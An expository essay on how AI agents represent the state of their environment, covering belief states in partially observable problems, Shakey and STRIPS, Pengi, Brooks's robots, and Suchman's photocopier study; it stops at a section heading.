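# How AI agents represent the state of their world, and how to test what they know about it

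## What it means for an agent to represent the state of the world

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions that affect an environment. A robot that delivers parcels in an office building is an agent, and so is a program that repairs software by opening files, editing them and running tests. Such agents rarely see everything that matters to the outcome. The robot's camera shows one stretch of corridor, and the program reads one file at a time. Researchers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether such an agent needs to keep a model of what it cannot see or can do well using only what it has just perceived. The question has returned with agents built on language models. It also matters to people who supervise agents and want to know what an agent takes its situation to be, because they can find out only if something in the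 agent corresponds to what they are asking about.

### Observation, action and state

The state of an environment is everything about it at one moment that affects what can happen next. At each step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The action helps determine the next state, which produces the next observation. An observation usually contains less information than the state. If observations do not determine the state, the environment is partially observable.

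*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot that has a correct map of a large building but can still be unsure where it is. The robot sometimes stays put when it tries to move, or goes too far, and a T-junction can look like an L-junction to its sensors. It may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but have no way of telling which.

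A policy is the rule, learned or written, that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. The simplest policies use only the latest observation. In the building, such a policy takes the same action at every junction that looks the same, so the robot can go round a loop forever. Some randomness helps because the robot sometimes breaks out of the loop, but it needs memory to do much better. The most complete memory is the history, the whole sequence of observations and actions so far. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from this history to a probability for each action.

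A language-model agent runs this loop over text. The model reads a record of past observations and actions and writes a continuation. A surrounding program extracts an action from the continuation, carries it out and adds the result to the record. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) divide the agent into a procedure that writes the history as a string, a model that continues the string, and a parser that extracts the action from the continuation. In their analysis, step-by-step reasoning and scratchpads change the string or the parsing, but the policy is still a map from histories to actions. The text the model can read at a given step is its context. Contexts are finite, so on a long task the program has to cut or summarise the record.

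### The belief state

An agent's history of observations and actions keeps growing, and most of it soon stops mattering. The mathematical theory of these problems, which operations researchers developed as partially observable Markov decision processes, replaces the history with a more compact belief state. A belief state gives the probability of each possible state, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. Keeping only the most probable state would be less work, but Kaelbling and colleagues consider it insufficient in general. An agent that keeps only its best guess cannot recognize when it is lost and may do better to stop and read a sign.

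Updating a belief state takes two pieces of knowledge. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The observation function $O(s',a,o)$ gives the probability of observation $o$ once action $a$ has led to $s'$. From the old belief $b$, the new belief $b'$ follows by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

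For each candidate state, the agent adds up the probabilities that its action led there from each possible starting state, weighted by the old probability of that starting state. This is the prediction step. In the correction step, the agent multiplies that sum by the probability of the actual observation in the candidate state. It then divides every result by the total across all candidate states, so that the new probabilities add up to one. Leaving out the prediction step produces wrong beliefs whenever actions can change the state, a mistake that Chattopadhayay and Halder report in an earlier version of their own algorithm.

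A correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that no further detail about the past would improve the agent's estimate of the present state or raise its expected reward. Much of the case for models rests on this result. It holds only if the two functions are right and somebody has listed the possible states beforehand, in whatever categories seemed natural to them.

### A key in four drawers

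Suppose that a key is in one of four closed drawers, each with probability 1/4. An agent opens drawer 1 and finds it empty. Opening a drawer does not move the key, so the prediction step leaves the probabilities unchanged. The observation "drawer 1 is empty" has probability 0 if the key is in drawer 1 and probability 1 if it is in any other drawer. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities gives 0, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4, and dividing by their sum, 3/4, gives the new belief of 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. If drawer 2 is also empty, the remaining two drawers have probability 1/2 each. An agent that always opens the most probable drawer, choosing the lowest number in a tie, needs 2.5 openings on average to find the key.

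Suppose another agent holds no probabilities. It follows the rule "open the next unopened drawer" and stores only which drawers it has opened. It opens the same drawers in the same order as the agent that uses probabilities, so it also needs 2.5 openings on average. An observer can't tell the two agents apart by watching them search this chest. If opened drawers stay open, the rule-following agent doesn't even need to store a list, because it can see which drawers it has opened.

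Whether the rule matches the belief state depends on the problem. If the key is in drawer 4 with probability 7/10 and in each of the others with probability 1/10, an agent with a belief state opens drawer 4 first and averages 1.6 openings, while an agent following the rule still starts at drawer 1 and averages 3.4. If somebody occasionally puts the key back into a drawer that the agent has already searched, an agent whose belief state allows for this will eventually search that drawer again, while an agent following the rule never will. A tester can therefore change the problem to distinguish two agents that behave the same way on the original.

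Fragments can be enough in less trivial cases too. In the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues, one of two doors hides a reward of 10 and the other a tiger, with a penalty of 100. The agent can listen, for a penalty of 1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85 per cent of the time. The best policy for an agent that starts with no information is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then open the door on the side with fewer sounds. The agent could update a belief about the tiger's location after every sound, and that belief would stand at about 0.97 when it opens the door, but it doesn't need this figure. It only has to keep its place in a small diagram, called a "plan graph", which amounts to keeping a running count. If the agent hears correctly only 65 per cent of the time, the required lead rises from two to five and the diagram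 gets larger. The size of such diagrams can't be bounded in advance.

*Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, by Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, gives a starker example, a four-by-four grid in which every cell except the goal looks the same. The best policy alternates "down" and "right" until the agent reaches the goal. The correct belief about the agent's position changes each time it returns to "down", but the two-step rule works without tracking that belief.

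In both papers, however, an algorithm with a complete model of the problem computed the small rule by working through the space of possible beliefs. The procedure therefore depended on beliefs throughout, even though the finished agent holds none. Training might similarly produce a neural network that holds no belief, or it might produce one that computes a belief at every step. We cannot tell which from the network's success at the task.

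### What the text record leaves open

A belief is a function of the history, so a language-model agent whose whole record fits in its context has the information it needs to compute the belief, but it may not do the computation. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that two records can imply the same belief and still differ as text. If one agent opened drawer 1 and then drawer 2, and another opened them in the reverse order, both should now assign probability 1/2 to each remaining drawer. Because the strings differ, though, nothing in the construction guarantees that both agents will take the same next action. A particular model may still work out the belief from the text each time it runs, well or badly.

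Some designs take that burden off the acting model. Chattopadhayay and Halder put the update rule in a separate module, pass the resulting probabilities to the language model and hide the raw log from it. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) trains one model to maintain beliefs marked with their uncertainty and another to act on them. *PABU* (2026) replaces the growing record with a short text that a learned function revises after each step. *Belief Memory* (2026) argues that when existing memory systems store notes for later use, they record conclusions from noisy evidence as if they were established. For example, an agent that has seen one booking may write down "prefers aisle seats", and the note won't show that this was uncertain when the agent reads it later.

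### The position on the board and the rules of the game

Much of the argument about whether agents have "world models" mixes up separate questions. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, and Zhu both complain that the term has no settled meaning. A state representation is something in the agent that stands for the current state or part of it, such as a chess player's memory of where the pieces are. A world model is whatever lets the agent predict the next state from a state and an action, such as knowledge of how the pieces move. An agent can have either one without the other, since a person who has never learned the rules can memorise a position, and a grandmaster who hasn't seen the board still knows the rules.

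*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) treats observation, state and dynamics as distinct. Zhu gives an example of how a trained system can predict well without representing its environment. If a network component converts every history into the same constant, the next value is perfectly predictable but carries no information about the environment.

Either thing can be explicit or implicit. It is explicit if the agent stores it as a separate part that someone can read or replace, such as a map file, a table of probabilities or the list of opened drawers. It is implicit if an investigator can recover it only from behaviour or from activations, the numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its output. A single agent can mix the two. According to Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, current language-model agents often have pieces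 of a world model spread over prompts, model weights, stored notes, tools and controlling code, where developers find them hard to inspect or update. (Upreti and colleagues use "world model" for the current task and the agent's own condition as well as for how the environment works, so their term covers state representations too.)

*A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, applies the term "implicit world modeling" to systems that turn images and instructions directly into actions, with no separate representation of state or dynamics. By that definition, almost any competent policy trivially has a world model. A claim that an agent has an implicit model is meaningful only if its proponents can explain how to recover the model and what result would count against the claim.

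### Keeping a model, or looking again

One reason for an agent to model its world is that the current observation does not determine the state, so an optimal policy needs the full history or an equivalent belief (*Agent-BRACE*). An agent must also decide whether another observation would teach it enough to be worth making, and representing its own uncertainty helps it do so. Oh argues that a model of how the environment responds can serve many goals and lets an agent simulate dangerous actions without taking them, whereas a policy learned by trial and error must be relearned when the goal changes.

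Upreti and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a failure that a missing model could cause. A coding agent corrects "less than" to "less than or equal", hits a different error, edits the file again and restores the original mistake because it has no model of its earlier edit. A theorem on general agents goes further and derives a world model from competence across enough different goals. In its strongest form, this position holds that a competent agent must carry information about the world somewhere and use it, though not necessarily in a symbolic map or an explicit store.

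The opposing view comes from robotics and game-playing programs, especially the work of Rodney Brooks and of Philip Agre and David Chapman. One objection is the amount of computation that explicit beliefs require. A belief state over thirty yes-or-no facts has more than a billion entries, whereas the largest problem that Cassandra and colleagues looked at had 23 states. Even Chattopadhayay and Halder, who favour explicit beliefs, acknowledge that exact solutions are in general intractable for a limited number of steps, and that no algorithm finds them in every case for an unlimited number. An explicit belief state also requires transition and observation functions, and *PABU* acknowledges that in practice nobody has the environment's dynamics or the ideal way of summarising a history. Finally, a stored description becomes outdated as soon as someone else moves something, while the environment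 itself is always current.

An agent that looks again when it needs to needs to represent much less. A deictic representation picks out a thing by its relation to the agent and its current activity, such as "the cup I am reaching for", so the agent needs no inventory of cups. The broader view, known as situated action, holds that agents mostly improvise from the circumstances at hand and use plans as one resource among others. Even at its strongest, this position allows for memory, such as the list of opened drawers. Its proponents deny that what an agent remembers has to be a description of the state.

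So the two sides differ most when checking again is difficult, impossible or misleading. An agent can easily check again whether a drawer is open, but it can't look again at a file that has been deleted. A web page can look the same whether it belongs to a real shop or to a copy built for a test.

Since a belief and a fragment can produce the same behaviour, researchers have approached the dispute in several ways. Engineers have built agents with and without models, field observers have watched how people act when they have a plan, and theorists have proved which agents must contain a model. Other researchers train probes, small classifiers that read a stated fact from a network's activations, or check whether a model's behaviour fits any single consistent state. Some run controlled experiments with language-model agents that see only part of their environment, and others ask models about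 their own circumstances. Evidence also comes from one investigated incident, in which agents acting on the real internet took it for a simulation.

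## Systems built with and without a world model

### Shakey's list of facts

From 1966 to 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute in California worked on Shakey, a mobile robot that rolled from room to room and pushed large boxes. It had touch-sensitive feelers, an optical range-finder and a television camera. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey The Robot*, credits it with a limited ability to perceive and model its environment. Its planning program, STRIPS, kept an explicit model of the rooms and used it to work out sequences of actions. According to Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, most research on automatic planning used the same framework for many years.

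The model was a list of sentences in formal logic, stating, for example, that the robot was in room R1, that box 1 was in room R2, and that door D1 connected the two rooms. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) needed about 160 sentences to describe a typical state of Shakey's test environment, which had seven rooms, eight doors and several boxes.

For each action the robot could perform, the programmers wrote an operator with three parts. The precondition states what must be true before the action, the delete list contains the sentences the action makes false, and the add list contains the sentences it makes true. For example, to go through door D1 from room R1 to room R2, the robot must be in R1 and the door must connect the two rooms. The operator then deletes "the robot is in R1" and adds "the robot is in R2".

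Fikes and colleagues show how STRIPS plans to fetch a box. The robot is in R1, box 1 is in R2, and the goal is that some box be in R1. STRIPS first tries to prove the goal from its list and fails. It then looks for an operator that would add the missing sentence, "box 1 is in R1", and finds one for pushing a box through a door. That operator requires the robot to be in the same room as the box, so this becomes a subgoal. The robot can achieve it by going through door D1, and the preconditions for doing so already hold. STRIPS applies the two operators to its list in turn, proves the goal from the result, and returns a plan in which the robot goes through D1 into R2, then pushes box 1 through D1 into R1.

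The delete and add lists also settled what logicians call the frame problem. An action changes a few facts and leaves most alone, but a purely logical description has to state the unchanged facts too. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) point out in *STRIPS* that an earlier system by Cordell Green needed a special axiom stating that boxes stay where they are when the robot moves, and that the program might have to prove this again after every move. STRIPS assumes that whatever an operator's lists don't mention stays the same. This saves a great deal of work, but the planner can't represent changes that the robot didn't cause. Fikes and Nilsson later wrote that STRIPS had assumed that only one action happens at a time, that actions are effectively instantaneous, and that nothing changes except as a result of the planned actions.

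### Acting when the list is wrong

When Shakey carried out a plan, the result often differed from what the planner expected. The SRI group had never assumed that their model was complete. Munson's *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* (1971) starts from the premise that a robot's software cannot fully model its surroundings, so the robot must check whether its plan is working.

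A program called PLANEX did the checking. For each point in a plan, it computed a "kernel", the set of sentences that must be true for the rest of the plan to succeed. After every action it tested these kernels, starting with the goal and working backwards. The first kernel it could prove determined the next action. PLANEX could therefore skip steps that had become unnecessary and repeat steps that had failed. If it couldn't prove any kernel, it called STRIPS for a new plan.

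*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes an anticipated run in which the robot has to bring three boxes together. The robot's list puts box 1 in the wrong place when that box is already beside box 2, omits a fifth box, and shows a closed door as open. On its way to box 1, the robot bumps into the unlisted box, backs away, takes a picture and adds the box to its list. PLANEX repeats the step by a new route. The robot arrives where the list puts box 1, touches nothing, takes another picture and corrects the list. PLANEX can now prove that boxes 1 and 2 are together, so it skips the push and sends the robot to fetch box 3 from the next room. The robot finds the door closed and no kernel holds, so STRIPS plans a longer route through two other doors.

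That scenario was hypothetical, but Fikes and colleagues report a similar recovery by the physical robot. On its way through one room to another, Shakey found a box blocking the second door. PLANEX was using a general version of the plan, with variables in place of particular doors and rooms, so it could substitute a fourth room and reroute the robot through it.

In all these cases the robot found the error only by encountering it. PLANEX tested its kernels against the list of sentences, and the list changed only when a sensor reported something. If somebody had moved box 3 while the robot was in another room, every test would have kept passing until the robot arrived and found the box missing. Fikes and Nilsson also concede that the monitor accepted sensor reports without considering that they might be wrong. It didn't gather more data when it couldn't tell whether a sentence was true. *Development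 of STRIPS for real-world robotics*, a set of course notes, describes how Shakey's uncertainty about its own location grew as it moved, until it passed a threshold and the robot used its camera to get a new fix. Shakey therefore had a simple belief state for its location, but only one best guess for the boxes and doors.

Planning was also slow. On the computer that Fikes and colleagues used, a four-action plan took about three minutes, and a seven-action plan for pushing three boxes together took fourteen. Storing earlier plans and reusing parts of them cut the fourteen minutes to under five. They rejected making a whole new plan after each step because it would take too much computation. Shakey could tolerate these delays because the boxes did not move on their own. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, accepts even an agent that follows its plan without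 checking the results, if the task is simple and the surroundings are carefully engineered.

### Pengi

Philip Agre and David Chapman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built a program called Pengi to play Pengo, a video game that keeps changing while the player decides what to do. Spector's *Situated Activity* reproduces their description of the game. The player moves a penguin around a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it, and the bees kill the penguin if they get close enough. Both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide, and the player wins by sliding blocks into bees. Agre and Chapman (1987) write in *Pengi* that the program engages in "complex, apparently planful activity without requiring explicit models of the world".

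Pengi has a visual system, a simple motor system and a central system that connects them. The central system is combinational logic, a network of gates whose output depends only on its present input, so it stores nothing. The visual system follows a theory by the psychologist Shimon Ullman, who proposed that people answer questions about a scene by running short "visual routines". These combine basic operations such as shifting the focus of attention, marking a location and tracing a line. Pengi stores almost all its state in markers, which stay on a chosen bee or block while the program deals with it. At each moment the network receives the results of the latest visual operations and selects a move and what to look for next.

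The network receives deictic representations. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, use the example "the-bee-I-am-chasing". A STRIPS-like program would give each bee a permanent name, such as BEE-34 or BEE-35. "The-bee-I-am-chasing" refers to whichever bee the agent is chasing at the moment. Pengi can register that this bee is running away without identifying which bee it is. If somebody secretly swapped two identical bees, a list of named bees would be wrong about both, but nothing in Pengi would need correcting. A tester who searched Pengi for a record of BEE-34 would find none, although the program plays competently against that bee. Agre (1988) goes further in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, where he says that objective identity is always hard to establish and usually hinders an agent in the middle of an activity.

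In Agre and Chapman's most detailed example, no ice block is in line with the bee. The penguin could, however, kick a nearby block to the right, so that it slides until it hits a second block and stops. The first block would then be in line with the bee, and the penguin could walk round and kick it again. A planner would produce four steps: go to the left side of the block, kick it, go to the top of the block, and kick it again. A program carrying out this plan would have to keep checking for many things that might spoil it. For example, the bee might wander off, or another bee might attack or disturb the blocks.

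Pengi produces the same four moves without a plan. Its visual routines look for a few arrangements on the board:

- If a block next to the penguin is in line with a bee and nothing lies between them, Pengi kicks it.
- If such a block is close but not adjacent, Pengi moves the penguin towards it, because the bee may still be in line when the penguin arrives.
- If no block is in line, but one block could slide to a stop against another and end up in line, Pengi sends the penguin to the first block in order to kick it.

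The third rule leads to the first kick. That kick changes the board so that the second rule applies, and then the first rule. A program following the plan makes the final kick because it has reached step four, whereas Pengi makes it because a block is now in line with a bee. Pengi has no record that the kick completes anything. If the bee moved into line with another block halfway through, Pengi could use that block immediately.

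Pengi's response to an arrangement depends on what is likely to happen next, and Agre and Chapman complained that readers had taken them to mean that the future was irrelevant to it. But the program doesn't simulate the blocks sliding. Its designers knew how blocks slide, imagined the situations that a player would meet, and built suitable responses into the network. They used their own model of Pengo to produce a player that has no explicit model, much as Cassandra and colleagues used a full model of a problem to compute a rule that could then run without one.

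Pengi is a counterexample to the general claim that an agent needs an explicit model or a plan to pursue goals flexibly. How far the result extends to other tasks depends on how much they resemble Pengo, which suits this design unusually well. The board is always on the screen, so the agent can find almost everything it needs by looking again. Agre and Chapman write that most human activities are less hectic, have more complex goals and require more remembering. They had only partly implemented the network, and they report that Pengi played "a pretty decent game" but regularly did silly things in situations they hadn't yet covered.

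### What plans are for

Agre and Chapman objected to treating a plan as a computer program that a simple mechanism carries out line by line, though not to plans themselves. They pointed out that planning takes a lot of computation, that the world is unpredictable, that such a mechanism needs detailed instructions, and that connecting a plan's words with things takes work. For example, an instruction to put block A on block B is easy to follow if every block has a bar code, but finding the right suitcase in an airport takes knowledge that the plan doesn't contain.

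In their alternative, which drew on Lucy Suchman's studies of how people use plans, a plan is a piece of communication that its user has to interpret. Agre and Chapman gave three people who didn't know the area a single sentence of directions from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway. The directions were to turn left outside, follow the street to its end, go straight across Essex, turn left "up the hill" and then take the first right, after which they would see the station on their left. The directions left out a fence the walkers had to get round, a parking lot they could mistake for the first right, and the lack of an "Essex" sign near the crossing. All three people found the station. They could follow "up the hill" because they could see only one hill from that corner.

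Agre and Chapman videotaped people playing cooperative arcade games, and the players treated spoken instructions the same way. A player told to turn left might first turn right to kill a monster that would otherwise shoot her in the back. Both players still thought she had followed the instruction.

Chapman later built this idea into a second program, Sonja, which plays a dungeon game by itself but can also take advice (*Vision, Instruction, and Action*, 1990). When told "Go in and get the amulet", it searches the scene for an amulet inside a room, ignores a closer one outside, and kills a ghost that blocks the doorway before going in. To do this, its simulated visual system has to recognise rooms, doorways and what is inside what. The program can't determine from the scene alone which of several reasonable things to do next, so the instruction supplies that information. So even in this line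 of work, an agent can benefit from a description that somebody made earlier, if it can match the description to what is in front of it.

### Brooks's layered robots

Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, applied similar ideas to physical robots. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), he divided a robot's control program into layers, each of which produces a complete behaviour. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and one above that makes it head for distant places it senses. Each layer connects sensors to motors through simple machines with very little memory, and the layers share no central map. A higher layer can override signals in a lower one, but the lower layer otherwise keeps running, so a robot that is exploring still avoids a person who steps in front of it.

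Herbert, a robot that Jonathan Connell built in Brooks's laboratory, wandered around offices collecting drink cans. Its parts coordinated largely by sensing physical events. The arm started reaching when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something interrupted a beam between its fingers, so no component had to signal to the hand that it had found a can. The hand would also take a can that a person held out to it, although nobody had planned for that.

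In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks summed up the approach by claiming that the world is its own best model. The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough. The robots are stronger evidence for this than Pengi in one respect, because they used real sensors in offices that people hadn't simplified for them. But their tasks were modest, and nearly everything they needed was within sensor range when they needed it. When a robot had to return to a place out of sight, Brooks's own group had it store a map. Maja Matarić's robot Toto recorded walls and corridors as landmarks and used the connections between them to find its way back. Toto's map was spread across many small behaviours, and no separate planner read it, but it was still a stored representation of places that the robot could not currently sense.

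### The cost of keeping a model current

The critique of planning has three premises: a complete model takes too much work to keep current, most of it is irrelevant to the next action, and the agent can look at the world again. Shakey's planning times and the frame problem support the first premise. So do Chapman's proofs, which Agre and Chapman cite, that planning runs into severe computational limits and that these get worse as descriptions of actions become more realistic.

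But few people have proposed a complete model of the world. Shakey's list held only a tiny fraction of the facts about its seven rooms, and the kernels left out most of that list. The objection that a model takes too much work is strongest against one that has to answer any question, and weaker against one that covers a few important facts that change slowly, such as which doors are locked.

An agent without a model can have a cost problem too. Matthew Ginsberg made this argument in *Universal Planning: An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea* (1989). His main target was Marcel Schoppers's "universal plans", which specify in advance what to do in every situation, and he extended the criticism to Pengi. If an agent has $n$ yes-or-no inputs, there are $2^n$ possible combinations of inputs. If it can choose among $k$ actions, there are

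$$k^{2^n}$$

different policies that respond only to the present input. A description of $L$ bits can distinguish at most $2^L$ policies, so a description long enough to pick out any one of them needs about $2^n \log_2 k$ bits. With 20 inputs and four actions, that is about two million bits. With 30 inputs, it is about two billion. Most policies can't be written much more briefly. The agent has escaped a table of probabilities over all possible states and may now need a table of actions just as large.

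Chapman's main reply, in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, was that we can learn little about useful policies by counting all possible ones. A typical policy in Ginsberg's count assigns actions to situations at random. But in Pengo, one rule about blocks in line with bees covers an enormous number of boards. The visual system also reduces each board to a few relevant facts before the network responds. Chapman also described Blockhead, a program in the style of Pengi that could solve Ginsberg's example problem of stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake".

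Both arguments are sound within their scope. Ginsberg's count rules out any method that would work for arbitrary policies, and Chapman's programs show that some tasks have enough regularity for a small network. Neither argument provides a way to tell in advance whether a given task has enough. For Pengi, Agre and Chapman found the regularities themselves and chose visual operations that would detect them, so they did some of the work that the program would otherwise have done while running.

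### What the next action depends on

Pengi is good evidence that most facts about the board don't matter at any given moment. To decide whether to kick a block, it must check whether a bee is in line with the block, but it can ignore a bee trapped in the far corner. The kernels in PLANEX likewise record only what the rest of the plan requires.

However, someone or something has to determine what is relevant. The programmers did this in Pengi, and a search through the model did it in STRIPS. An agent whose tasks change can't rely on a fixed choice. For example, a locked door at the other end of the building doesn't affect the agent's next step down the corridor until the agent learns that it has to deliver something behind that door.

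David Kirsh developed this objection in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991), a reply to Brooks. He agreed that an agent can do a surprising amount without concepts if its perception responds directly to features that matter for the task. This works when the agent's immediate surroundings, seen from its own position, determine what to do. Kirsh's examples of activities where they don't include predicting what another agent will do, taking precautions against something that hasn't happened yet, following a new recipe, and working out how much paper a parcel needs before cutting any. Kirsh argued that these activities require concepts, which let an agent treat different appearances as the same thing and apply what it learned in one situation to another.

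Sonja weakens part of this objection, because it follows new instructions while representing things mainly by their roles in its current activity. But Chapman had to give it ways of recognising rooms and containment that look a good deal like concepts. The parcel example is harder for Brooks's position, because the right action depends on whether the paper will go round the box, and no sensor can detect that before the cut. The agent has to predict it or risk wasting the paper. Trying is a reasonable substitute for predicting when failure has minor consequences, so Kirsh's examples matter most when the consequences are serious.

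### Looking again

Brooks's claim about the world as a model depends on the agent being able to get information when it needs it. People often arrange things so that they can. Agre and Chapman mention tying a string round a finger and writing on a scratch pad, which leave information where the person will come across it again. *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) treats the conventions that agents maintain as part of their environment, and shows how these can simplify what an agent has to compute. A cook who always returns the knife to the same drawer doesn't have to keep track of where it is. But these arrangements take upkeep, and they fail when another person ignores them.

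Some facts are out of view. Shakey, for example, couldn't see from one room whether anyone had closed a door in another. Other facts are ambiguous even when the agent is looking at the scene. Kaelbling and colleagues imagined a robot at one of several identical junctions, which couldn't tell by looking which junction it was at.

Steven Whitehead and Dana Ballard studied this second problem in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (1991). Their learning program used deictic representations like Pengi's and had to pick up a green block from a simulated pile. Its view of the pile depended on which blocks it attended to. If it attended to irrelevant ones, a pile with the green block on top could look the same as one with the green block buried. Whitehead and Ballard called this perceptual aliasing, where states of the world that require different actions produce the same internal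 description.

Aliasing also interferes with learning. Suppose the program discounts a reward of 10 by 10% for each step of delay. A state one step from the reward is worth 9, and a state five steps away is worth about 5.9. If the two states look the same and occur equally often, the program learns a value of about 7.5 for both. It will then prefer this ambiguous view to an unambiguous one three steps from the reward, which is worth about 7.3, even when the ambiguous view is actually five steps away. The error can spread to other states, because the program uses the value of each state to estimate the value of those before it.

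Whitehead and Ballard solved this by making the program detect and avoid views whose values kept turning out too high. It learned to attend to the green block and the blocks on top of it, where different situations looked different. This supports looking again, since the agent solved the problem by choosing where to look, but it works only if some available view distinguishes the states. When two corridors look identical from every angle, or the relevant event is over, the agent has to use something it retained from earlier. That might be a full belief state or only a note of the last turn it took.

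### Whether Pengi uses symbols

Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon accepted that Pengi worked but disputed how it had been described. Simon had helped to found the research programme that explains thinking as the manipulation of symbols. *Situated Action* (1993), which he wrote with Vera, argues that this kind of explanation can cover rapid interaction with a changing environment. It defines a symbol broadly, as a pattern that stands for something, and a symbol system as one that can take in such patterns, process them and act on the result. These definitions don't require permanent names or long deliberation.

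Pengi easily meets that definition. When the program registers the-bee-I-am-chasing, some pattern in it stands for a bee. When it kicks a block because the block is in line with that bee, it applies a rule of the form "if this condition holds, do that", which psychologists in Simon's tradition had used for years. Vera and Simon concluded that such programs were interesting symbol systems with unusually direct links to perception and action, and that the programs gave no reason to abandon the symbolic approach.

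William Clancey replied in the same journal with *Situated Action: A Neuropsychological Interpretation* (1993), objecting that such a broad definition groups together things that work differently. A map or a written set of directions is a symbol structure that a person can look at, interpret and reinterpret, whereas a pattern of activity in a nervous system coordinates seeing and moving without anyone inside reading it. In Clancey's view, calling both of them symbols assumes the account of the mind that the two sides were disputing. He also argued that an observer can mistake a description of what a system does for a structure inside it, which he called the frame-of-reference problem.

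Much of this exchange is about a definition, but part of it is about facts that both sides could check. Pengi's inputs differ according to whether a block is in line with a bee, so it has something that stands for part of the current state. In that sense it has a state representation, though a small and short-lived one. It has no separate part that takes a board and a move and computes the next board, so it lacks an explicit world model like the one in STRIPS's operators. An investigator might still call its rules an implicit model of how blocks slide. Running Pengi again can't settle whether that is right, because we would expect the same moves either way. The hyphenated names can't settle it either, because Agre and Chapman chose them to label signals in a network that would play the same game without the labels.

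## The observer's description and what the agent can tell apart

People can have trouble working with a machine when its signals don't detect what the designer's names for them suggest. Lucy Suchman, a doctoral student in anthropology at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), filmed this happening in the early 1980s as people tried to use a photocopier.

### The photocopier

Xerox launched a large copier with many features and advertised that buyers only had to press a green button. Customers complained that it was "too complicated". In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, Suchman describes persuading her colleagues to install one at PARC and filming scientists and engineers having trouble with it. She concluded that the users were technically sophisticated enough but didn't know this particular machine. Meanwhile, her colleagues designed an "expert help system", a computer attached to the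 copier that displayed instructions on a screen.

In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), Suchman analysed a separate set of videotapes of people using the help system for the first time. Some worked in pairs, sharing a job that either person could have done alone. They had to tell each other what they thought was going on, so the tapes also captured their interpretations.

Users first answered questions on the screen, such as whether the original was bound and how many copies they wanted. The program used the answers to select a plan. Each screen of instructions ended with an action that the copier's sensors could detect, and this action brought up the next screen. To choose a screen, the program worked back from the last step of the plan to the step that still had to be done, much as PLANEX did for Shakey. The program kept no history of the user's actions.

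Suchman laid out her transcripts in four columns. The first contained everything the user said and did that the machine couldn't detect, such as reading aloud, pointing and asking questions. The second contained the few actions the sensors registered. The third showed what the machine displayed or did, and the fourth gave the designer's reasons for that response. The two middle columns contained everything that passed between the user and the machine.

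One user wanted four copies of a loose three-page document. The screen displayed an instruction to put all her originals in the document handler, a tray that feeds pages into the copier. She put in the first page.

| Visible only to an onlooker | Registered by the sensors | The copier's response | The designer's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has two more pages to copy | Paper in the handler | Displays the instruction to press Start | The originals are loaded |
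| She expects four copies of page 1 | Start selected | Prints four copies and displays "The copies have been made" | The job is complete |
| She removes page 1 to make room for page 2 | Handler empty | Displays the instruction to remove the copies | The user is clearing up |
| She loads page 2 and expects to copy it | Paper in the handler | Displays the instruction to remove the originals | The user has not finished clearing up |

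After the copies came out, the user asked, "So it made four of the first?" Anyone who knew the copier would have realised from this question that she was copying one page at a time, as older machines required. But the machine could not hear her. Its message that the copies had been made was so brief that she could have taken it as a yes. When the instruction to remove the originals reappeared, she thought it described what she had just done with page 1. She waited for the copier to continue, but the program would not proceed until she emptied the handler.

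Suchman concedes that a test for more than one page is easy to imagine. That test would have caught this mistake, but not a user loading two pages out of three. The instruction was to load "all" the originals, and no sensor in the handler could detect how many pages were still in the user's hand.

The missing history caused trouble for another pair. They were making two-sided copies of a bound document, so they had to make a loose master copy first and then feed it through the handler. When they had finished the master and moved on, the screen again displayed instructions for copying a bound document. "We've done all that," one of them said. The copier's sensors registered nothing to distinguish this stage from the beginning of the job. This is an everyday case of the aliasing that Whitehead and Ballard found in their learning program. The users tried opening and closing an attachment in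 the hope that the machine would "think we're done". They finally got past the problem by returning to the first screen and changing their answer about whether the document was bound. Earlier, when the same pair repeated a job at a reduced size, the program had correctly skipped the steps they had already completed. It had no history then either, but the closed cover happened to give it enough information to pick the right step.

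Suchman chose tasks that she had already seen cause problems, and she presents selected sequences without counting how often each kind of problem occurred. The tapes are therefore weak evidence of how common these misunderstandings are, but they show exactly where the errors occurred. For example, one screen listed as an assumption that the first page was on the glass, but the copier could detect only that the user had closed the cover.

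### The frame-of-reference problem

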